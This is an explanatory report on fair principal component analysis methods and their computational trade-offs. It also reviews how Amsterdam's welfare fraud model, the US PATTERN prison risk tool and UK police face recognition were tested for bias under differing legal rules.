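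Finding the best projection is NP-hard if the number of groups can grow without limit, even when the projection keeps only one direction. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give polynomial-time algorithms for a large class of problems that have no known ones. Tantipongpipat and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard using maximum cut, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two sets so that as many links as possible run between them.

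The proof converts a network with n nodes into data with n measurements and looks for a direction (u₁, …, uₙ) of length 1 that keeps a target variance for every group. Each node j has two groups. The first varies only along measurement j and meets the target only if uⱼ² is at least 1/n. The second varies equally along every other measurement and meets the target only if uⱼ² is at most 1/n. Both groups can therefore meet the target only if uⱼ is 1/√n or −1/√n, and the sign places node j on one of two sides. A final group has covariances based on the network's links and meets the target only if enough links run between the two sides. A method that could determine whether such a direction exists could therefore also determine whether the network has a cut of the required size.

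This proof covers the objective of maximising the smallest variance, and it needs 2n + 1 groups for n measurements. A comparison of a few races or age bands has far fewer groups, though an audit of intersecting characteristics could come closer to that number.

An exact polynomial-time algorithm exists if the number of groups, k, and the number of directions, d, are both fixed. The variance kept for each group is a quadratic function of the entries of the kept directions, so its derivatives are linear, and the search reduces to solving a limited number of systems of linear equations. But the exponent in the running time grows with k + d², and d² is already 100 for ten directions, so the algorithm is only of theoretical interest.

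### Repeated ordinary PCA

Semidefinite programs are slow when there are many measurements. The standard bound on their running time grows as n^6.5, where n is the number of measurements, so doubling n multiplies the bound by about 90. In Tantipongpipat and colleagues' experiments, each run took less than half a second with 23 measurements and 10 to 15 seconds with 59. The number of people hardly affects the running time, because the program uses only the groups' covariance matrices.

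Both teams therefore also solve the relaxed problem with multiplicative weights, a reweighting method similar to the one MinimaxFair uses for classifiers. Each round runs ordinary PCA on a weighted sum of the groups' covariance matrices, then raises the weights of the groups with the highest losses. A computer can solve this PCA step exactly for any weights, whereas the classification version often has to rely on a heuristic learner.

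If each of the k groups has total variance at most 1, the error after T rounds is provably at most √(2 ln k/T). Guaranteeing a solution within 0.01 of the optimum for two groups would take about 13,900 rounds. Samadi and colleagues used much larger steps than the theory allows and needed only 10 to 20 rounds, which let them process data with up to a thousand measurements in less than a minute. Large steps give up the guarantee of convergence, but each round's weighted PCA still gives a limit on how good any solution could be, so the algorithm can stop once its own solution is close to that limit.

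The theory covers the average of the projections from all rounds, which may not itself be a projection. In the worked example, weighted PCA keeps x whenever group A has more than 20% of the weight and y whenever it has less. The game switches between the two, keeping x in about four rounds out of five. The average is the earlier two-dimensional solution, so a rounding step is needed. Ties like this one are a coincidence of the invented numbers, and Tantipongpipat and colleagues found that their solutions for real data were always corners already.

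### A search over one number

With two groups, the weights reduce to a single number: t for group A and 1 − t for group B. Shen and colleagues use the convex region described in the previous section, in which each point gives the two groups' losses under some projection. The best projection is on the region's boundary, and weighted PCA finds the boundary point for any t. Let φ(t) be the lowest weighted loss that a projection can achieve:

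φ(t) = minₚ [t × loss_A(P) + (1 − t) × loss_B(P)]

This function is concave, so any local peak is also its highest point, and its value there equals the lowest possible worst loss. In the worked example, keeping x gives a weighted loss of 1 − t and keeping y gives 4t. The lower of the two is highest at t = 0.2, where both equal 0.8. A standard one-dimensional search finds the peak after a modest number of PCA runs. If two directions tie there, as they do in this example, a further step combines them so that the groups' losses match.

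Tantipongpipat and colleagues had already suggested a binary search over the same weight. Shen and colleagues add the geometric explanation, a treatment of ties and a direct comparison of running times. The table gives some of these times in seconds.

| Data | Measurements | Directions kept | Ordinary PCA | Shen and colleagues | Samadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | 173 | 30 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 13.73 |
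| Faces | 1,764 | 50 | 4.82 | 6.68 | 53.99 |
| Faces | 1,764 | 200 | 4.68 | 8.71 | 58.20 |

Shen and colleagues summarise their method's speed-up over the older method as eightfold, though it ranges from about sevenfold to elevenfold on the two larger data sets. Their method was at most 86% slower than ordinary PCA. It equalised the groups' losses almost exactly, while the older method left noticeable differences.

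The loss in accuracy varied much more than the extra computing time. Across four data sets and different numbers of directions, fair PCA raised the total reconstruction error by between 0.01% and 20%.

Shen and colleagues also say that their method extends naturally to three groups, because the region of possible losses stays convex when there are more than two measurements. The three-group example above contradicts this if we add a third measurement that never varies. The best direction still has a worst loss of 1.30, and the relaxed optimum is still at most 1.06. If the region were convex, the two would be equal.

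A similar search can equalise reconstruction errors instead of marginal losses. Pelegrina and Duarte (2022), in *A novel approach for Fair Principal Component Analysis based on eigendecomposition*, minimise

α × average error + (1 − α) × (error of group B − error of group A),

where B is the group that ordinary PCA serves worse. For each α the solution again comes from a single eigenvector calculation. (Their printed matrix has the two groups the wrong way round, which would favour the group that is already better served.) They then search for the α that makes the errors most equal.

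When the groups are the same size, group A's covariance matrix gets a negative weight if α is below two thirds. The projection then avoids directions in which A varies, which is levelling down. Pelegrina and Duarte recognise that their search could increase both groups' errors, so they offer a second version that keeps both errors at or below B's error under ordinary PCA. Methods that minimise the worst marginal loss never need negative weights.

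### One direction at a time

Matakos and colleagues choose the d directions one at a time instead of solving for them all at once. Each direction is again the leading direction of a weighted sum of covariance matrices. With two groups, a one-dimensional search finds the exact solution at each step. With more groups the method is a heuristic, but in tests with three and four groups its results were close to a theoretical limit on the best possible result.

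In their tests with eight directions, their method was faster than the semidefinite program from Tantipongpipat and colleagues on nine of ten data sets, often by a wide margin. It took 0.7 seconds on a version of COMPAS with 189 features, compared with 143 for the semidefinite program, and 1.3 seconds on juvenile recidivism records from Catalonia, compared with 358. The exception was credit data with only 25 features.

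Solving every step exactly does not guarantee the best set of d directions, because an early choice limits the later ones. Matakos and colleagues report that their method often matches or beats the semidefinite program even on marginal loss, which the program optimises. Some of this advantage may arise because they solved the program for a target number of directions and then dropped some of them to compare smaller projections. The best smaller fair projection need not be contained in the larger one, so dropping directions may not give the program's best result.

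Xu and colleagues describe two other recent papers. *StablePCA*, by Wang and colleagues, uses the Mirror-Prox algorithm, a relative of the extragradient method, to maximise the variance kept for the worst-served group, and extends this approach to marginal loss. It also bounds the error from limited data and the error from stopping the algorithm early. *Worst-Case Low-Rank Approximations*, by Fries and colleagues, proves that solutions calculated from samples approach the correct solution as the samples grow, provided it is unique.

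### Why the first improvement is cheap

Xu and colleagues study a compromise between ordinary PCA and the minimax solution. Their fairness-regularised PCA minimises

average reconstruction error + λ × worst marginal loss,

where the designer chooses the penalty λ. A penalty of zero gives ordinary PCA, and a very large one approaches the minimax solution.

They prove that a small penalty usually reduces the worst loss in proportion to λ, while the average error rises only in proportion to λ². This is because ordinary PCA already minimizes the average error, and a curve is almost flat near its minimum, so turning the projection slightly hardly changes the average. The worst-served group's loss is not at its minimum, so the same turn can reduce it in proportion to the size of the turn.

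An invented example shows the difference. Two groups of equal size are measured on two variables, x and y. Group C has a variance of 5 in x and 1 in y, with a covariance of −1, while group D has a variance of 3 in both, with a covariance of 1. PCA on the pooled data keeps the x direction. The table shows the effect of turning the kept direction towards y.

| Turn | Loss, group D | Loss, group C | Average error |
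|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.24 | 2.000 |
| 2° | 0.93 | 0.31 | 2.002 |
| 4° | 0.86 | 0.39 | 2.010 |
| 8° | 0.72 | 0.59 | 2.039 |

Doubling the turn roughly doubles the improvement for group D and quadruples the rise in average error. Almost all of D's gain comes from a loss to group C, which is hard to see in the average error because the two changes nearly cancel out.

For a small λ, the worst loss falls by about 2ζλ and the average error rises by about ζλ². If one group is clearly worst served, ζ is a sum over every pair of a kept and a dropped direction:

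ζ = the sum of (covariance of the two directions in the worst-served group)² / (difference between their pooled variances).

Here there is only one pair, so ζ = 1²/(4 − 2) = 0.5. A penalty of 0.1 lowers D's loss by about 0.1 and raises the average error by about 0.005.

If ζ is zero, a small penalty does not change the optimal projection. This is the case in the earlier example with groups A and B, where the worst-served group has no covariance between x and y. Ordinary PCA stays optimal there until λ reaches 1.5. From that point, each unit of improvement for group B, including the first, raises average error by 1.5 units.

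Xu and colleagues also show when the compromise is just ordinary PCA with different group weights. This holds if, under the new weights, the last direction kept has strictly more variance than the first one dropped. If group k starts with weight qₖ, its new weight is

(qₖ + λαₖ)/(1 + λ),

where the αₖ add up to 1 and are positive only for groups that have the highest loss. With four equally weighted groups, a penalty of 0.1 and one group clearly worst served, that group's weight rises from 25% to about 32%.

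### Activity records from 6,055 people

Xu and colleagues tested the method on data from a 2011–2012 US health survey whose participants wore wrist motion sensors for a week. They averaged each person's records into a single day of 288 five-minute intervals, reduced these to two dimensions, and compared four age groups. They fitted the projections on 80% of the participants and measured losses on the rest, repeating this for 30 random splits.

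Across the 30 splits, a penalty of 0.1 reduced the worst group's loss by a median of 18.5% and raised the average reconstruction error by a median of only 0.053%. The worst group's loss fell in 29 of the splits. The table shows median losses on the held-out participants. Xu and colleagues calculated the change within each split before taking the median, so the change shown can differ from the difference between the two columns before it.

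| Age | Ordinary PCA | Penalty of 0.1 | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–17 | 291 | 237 | −54 |
| 18–39 | 151 | 179 | +24 |
| 40–64 | 85 | 108 | +22 |
| 65 and over | 132 | 150 | +18 |

The youngest group, which had been the worst served, gained at the expense of the other three, whose losses rose by about 14% to 26%. Together, those three lost slightly more than the youngest gained. The two headline percentages measure different things. Marginal loss is only the part of a group's error that a better projection could avoid, while 0.053% is a share of the whole error, most of which is unavoidable when two dimensions have to summarise 288. The fair projection barely raises the average error, but its effect on the three other groups is larger.

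Larger penalties reduced the worst loss only slightly further. Doubling the penalty to 0.2 brought the total reduction to 24.8% but tripled the cost to 0.153%. Doubling it again added almost nothing to the reduction. The full minimax solution gave the largest improvement on the training data but not on the held-out participants.

Small groups make overfitting worse. Xu and colleagues simulated one group of 135 people and another of 15, weighted the groups by size, and measured losses in the population they had sampled from. The worst loss averaged 2.85 with ordinary PCA, 2.72 with a penalty of 0.025 and 4.13 with the minimax solution. Fifteen people were too few to show which directions mattered for their group, so the minimax solution fitted noise and did worse than ordinary PCA. A small penalty limits how much such a group can distort the projection.

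### Do fairer projections make later decisions fairer?

People often use PCA to prepare data for a classifier, and one reason to balance reconstruction across groups is the hope that the classifier will then treat them more fairly. The main experiments in this section do not test this, because Samadi, Tantipongpipat, Shen, Matakos, Xu and their respective colleagues measure reconstruction, variance and running time, but not the error rates of classifiers trained on the reduced data. Xu and colleagues state that their criterion does not cover the fairness of later decisions.

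In a census experiment by Kleindessner and colleagues, hiding group membership narrowed the gap in selection rates for a linear classifier but hardly at all for a more flexible one. This is the closest evidence on whether balanced marginal losses lead to lower or more equal error rates, but it is weak.

In principle the effect could go either way. In the example of groups A and B, suppose both measurements are normally distributed. A classifier uses only the one direction the projection keeps to predict whether a person is above the mean on either x or y. Ordinary PCA keeps x, and the balanced projection keeps the direction that gives both groups a loss of 0.8.

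| What the classifier predicts | Error after ordinary PCA, A / B | Error after balanced PCA, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Above the mean on x | 0% / 0% | 7% / 17% |
| Above the mean on y | 50% / 50% | 43% / 33% |

If the outcome depends on x, balancing the losses makes predictions worse for both groups and creates a gap between them, with B worse off. If it depends on y, balancing helps both groups, and B gains more. A designer cannot tell which case applies from the marginal losses, because they are identical in both.

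Keeping more directions reduces this problem, because the projection is then less likely to drop the measurement that matters. A designer who knows how the data will be used can also test the effect directly by training the same classifier after ordinary PCA and after fair PCA, then comparing each group's errors on new people. With the faster algorithms, computing the fair projection as well adds only seconds.

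## Which error criteria do public bodies apply to risk tools?

Public bodies that test risk tools for bias mostly check whether some rate is equal across groups, but they choose different rates. Amsterdam compared the share of each group that its welfare tool wrongly flagged. The US Justice Department tests whether a prison risk score is equally valid for each race, and a British government laboratory compares how often police face recognition returns the wrong person for each group. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam never ran code to check whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency never audited its model for bias.

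### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check was a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. An investigator could demand bank statements from a flagged applicant, call them to a meeting or visit their home, but a flag did not lead to automatic rejection. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The model used 15 features. None stated an applicant's sex or ethnicity, though the model's designers knew some could act as proxies.

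Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned totals for each group. The table shows the original model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
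| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 60.4% | 66.7% |

Dutch applicants fare better in every row except the last, where non-Dutch applicants do because their flags were more often correct. ProPublica and Northpointe had disagreed over the same pattern in the COMPAS scores.

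Amsterdam chose to equalise the second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. The city reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so this burden should fall evenly on all groups. It rejected predictive value, which it considered too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to measure than the false positive rate, because staff have to investigate only the flagged applications. To calculate the rate, they would also need to know how many unflagged applications were in order.

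The two measures are related by

false positive share = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

The figures in the table imply base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. At those base rates, a model with equal false positive shares would have a false positive rate about 31% higher for non-Dutch applicants. The two measures differ less when few applications need investigation. With base rates of 5% and 10%, for example, equal shares would make the false positive rates differ by only about 6%.

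The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly investigated women more often than men, and apparently non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

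To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among past applicants who had needed investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the opposite among those who had not needed investigation. This weakens the statistical link between nationality and the label, so the model is less likely to rely on features that act as proxies for nationality. Unlike a constraint during training, reweighting does not directly control the false positive share, so designers have to check the result afterwards.

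On the earlier applications, the correction made the false positive shares for Western and non-Western nationalities almost equal. But the gap in predictive value between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened too. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it describes such trade-offs between criteria as mathematically guaranteed.

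The City of Amsterdam said a live pilot would determine whether the new method was better for residents. From June to August 2023, the reweighted model checked all incoming applications. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, which reversed the earlier bias. It mostly increased the number of investigations, and the chance that one found a problem barely changed. The city shelved the project in late November 2023.

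The extra investigations were fairly clearly due in part to the training data, in which more than half of the applications were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of the people they dealt with. A threshold suited to that data would flag far too many people in live use, and raising it could have reduced the number of investigations. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The applicants may have differed from earlier ones, and part of the gap may be chance, since the 22% comes from three months of data and has no published margin of error.

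In the pilot, the model was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers had been, so shelving it did not necessarily make decisions fairer for women or Dutch applicants. The city could not compare the model with the caseworkers directly, because the model had fully replaced their screening during the pilot.

The labels are also a weakness, because they came from past investigations and, as the city admitted, involved subjective judgement. The city failed to reproduce some of its earlier results when it reran them for the journalists, although the new ones were substantively the same. But Amsterdam published enough for outsiders to find these faults, and it stopped when the live results were poor. The MIT Technology Review story likewise concludes that the system was still neither fair nor effective.

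### PATTERN in US federal prisons

PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) scores people in US federal prisons on their risk of reoffending. People whose scores put them in the two lowest risk classes can use credits from prison programmes to move to supervised release or home confinement earlier. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to review, validate and publish the tool every year, according to the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency.

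The First Step Act directs reviewers to compare reoffending among people in the same risk class but from different demographic groups. This tests calibration, as Flores and colleagues did for COMPAS, rather than equal false positive rates. The reviews also measure how well the score ranks people. The National Institute of Corrections' *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* lists areas under the ROC curve of 0.75 to 0.79 for version 1.3. Those values are good for a recidivism tool, but they do not mean that error rates are similar across races, as the COMPAS dispute showed.

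The Justice Department's calibration results for PATTERN were mixed. In 2021 it found that the tool overestimated the risk of reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian people compared with white people, and underestimated the risk of violent reoffending for some minority groups. An overestimate can delay someone's release. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) covers the move to version 1.3, which corrected errors in the previous version. The errors were in how the tool was built and scored, so correcting them did not impose a fairness constraint.

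The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), the fourth in the series, again examines racial and ethnic neutrality. It adds information on individual items by race and ethnic group, which can help explain why groups' scores differ. For instance, a gap that comes mainly from past arrests may partly reflect policing.

### Police face recognition in the United Kingdom

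British police search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs, for faces that resemble a suspect's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software behind these searches. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies but including some police cadets, to search about 180,000 images, divided equally between women and men in three ethnic groups.

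The test measured false matches, where the software returns somebody else's photograph for a person who is not in the database, and missed matches, where it does not return the photograph of a person who is. The software returns only faces whose similarity score is above a threshold.

| Threshold | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women | Missed match, Black men |
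|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17.0% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 0.1% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. It was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, a difference that doesn't show up when the rates are broken down only by sex or only by ethnicity. The journalists Wilding and Boffey note in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the rate for Black women was almost 100 times that for white women. The exact ratio is unreliable because few searches for white women produced a false match, but the gaps by ethnicity, and between Black women and Black men, are far too large to be due to chance.

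A false match harms the person whose custody photograph the software returns, who usually resembles the suspect in sex and ethnicity. The laboratory therefore notes that the mix of people police search for can affect who appears in the results more than the algorithm's bias does. It calculated the results at a threshold of 0.70 for searches that matched the pattern of arrests. White men, who account for 69% of those arrests, would make up 29% of the top false matches, while Black women, who account for 1%, would make up 9%. The algorithm would therefore still expose Black women to a very disproportionate share of false matches.

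The laboratory calls a system equitable if error rates do not vary between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if it has no real consequences for the people concerned. This is an equality criterion with some tolerance. The second condition has a weakness, because a small test is less likely to find a significant difference. At a threshold of 0.85, the variation in false matches was not statistically significant, although the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women. At a rate of 1.2%, 120 of every 10,000 searches for Black women who were not in the database would return a false match.

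Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold. The chiefs reversed the change a month later, according to Wilding and Boffey, after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had reduced the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. According to police documents, it had greatly reduced bias by race, age and sex, but with a significant loss of "operational effectiveness".

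How much effectiveness the police lost depends on how many of the missing leads were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lowered the correct-match rate by about eight percentage points and cut the share of searches with a false match from 33% to zero. Many of the missing leads may therefore have pointed to the wrong person. But the test photographs were mostly clear, and a high threshold probably loses more correct matches when the image is blurred. The Home Office and police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use.

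The government did not publish the test until December 2025. The Home Office received the first results in March 2024, and ministers knew of the bias by October 2024, according to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Sarah Jones (2026). The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, which it called disappointing.

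The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found a range of thresholds at which the algorithm made no errors for any group. Outside that range, error rates again differed between groups. At one very strict threshold, the algorithm missed 9.8% of correct matches for Black women and 4.7% for Black men.

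The perfect score is strong evidence that the new algorithm is better than the old one, but it does not show that police can expect no errors. The test used the same 401 volunteers, whose photographs were generally good, and a set of images about a hundredth the size of the police database. Each search of the full database compares the suspect with far more strangers, so a false match is more likely at the same threshold.

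Wilding and Boffey reported that the Home Office expected the new algorithm to be operating in 2026. In November 2026 the police inspectorate still described bias in the system, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises Guardian coverage. The inspectors found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, which they had to corroborate before acting, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on matches. These failures matter as much as the error rates because the government's main safeguard against false matches is a human check.

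Police may do more bias testing in future. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause* reports that the data protection regulator has recommended that every police force routinely test for bias. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, says the government intends to create a statutory framework for these technologies and an independent body with power to enforce standards.

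### American law on group-specific thresholds

The law affects which methods a public body can use to equalise errors. American law distinguishes between disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race, and disparate impact, where a neutral rule disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification. Setting a separate threshold for each race may count as disparate treatment, even if the purpose is to equalise error rates.

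The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Public bodies must also comply with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, under which courts rarely accept classifications by race and are somewhat more willing to accept classifications by sex. PATTERN, for example, has separate scales for men and women but not for each race. Methods that use race only during training carry less legal risk than separate thresholds, though how much less is unsettled.

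Disparate impact law gives organisations a reason to look for unequal outcomes, but an executive order of April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directed federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. An order cannot repeal a statute, so people can still bring private claims under laws that recognise disparate impact, such as those on employment and housing. But an agency that finds a racial gap in error rates now faces less federal pressure to close it, and race-specific thresholds remain as risky as before.

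### European law on sensitive data

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health. This makes it harder to measure errors by ethnicity. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act created an exception that let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a broader one, Article 4a. The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. The regulation gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

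An organisation may use sensitive data to correct bias only if this is strictly necessary, and it must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must not pass the sensitive data to anyone else, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

These conditions are easier to meet with some methods than with others. An audit needs sensitive data only while it measures the errors, and reweighting or constrained training needs them only until the model is finished. Post-processing with a separate threshold for each ethnic group needs every applicant's ethnicity while the tool is in use, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete the data. The ban on sharing also makes an independent audit harder, though a city can run outsiders' tests itself and return only totals, as Amsterdam did.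 A correction by nationality, like Amsterdam's, may not need the exception, because nationality is not itself a special category.

Article 4a permits organisations to look for bias but does not specify which error rate should be equal. It also states that it does not require users of high-risk systems, or providers and users of other systems, to look for bias. The AI Act does require this of providers of high-risk systems, but the new regulation delays that duty. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that obligations for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Annex III includes tools that assess eligibility for public benefits.

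### No minimax criterion in these cases

None of these public bodies has adopted a minimax criterion. Their official tests all compare groups with one another, without checking how low the worst group's error could be. These are only a few cases, so an agency elsewhere could still use a minimax criterion.

A minimax test of overall error would have missed Smart Check's main problem, the original model's 18-point gap in false positive rates between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants. The model's figures imply similar overall error rates for the two groups, 42% for non-Dutch applicants and 40% for Dutch applicants. Minimising the highest false positive share would have been no better, because a tool that flags nobody has a share of zero.

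Face recognition suits the minimax criterion better, because the laboratory measured both kinds of error for every combination of sex and ethnicity. If a missed match is as bad as a false one, police applying the criterion would choose a threshold of 0.85, where the highest of these error rates is 4.7%. The highest rate is 17.0% at 0.90, 9.9% at 0.80 and 71.6% at 0.70. The largest gap between any two of the six groups is also smallest at 0.85, so the equality criterion would lead to the same choice.

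The minimax threshold can change if one error is worse than the other. It falls to 0.80 if a missed match counts more than about twice as much as a false one, and rises to 0.90 if a false match counts more than about 14 times as much as a missed one. The dispute between police forces and their critics is largely about these weights, which neither criterion determines.
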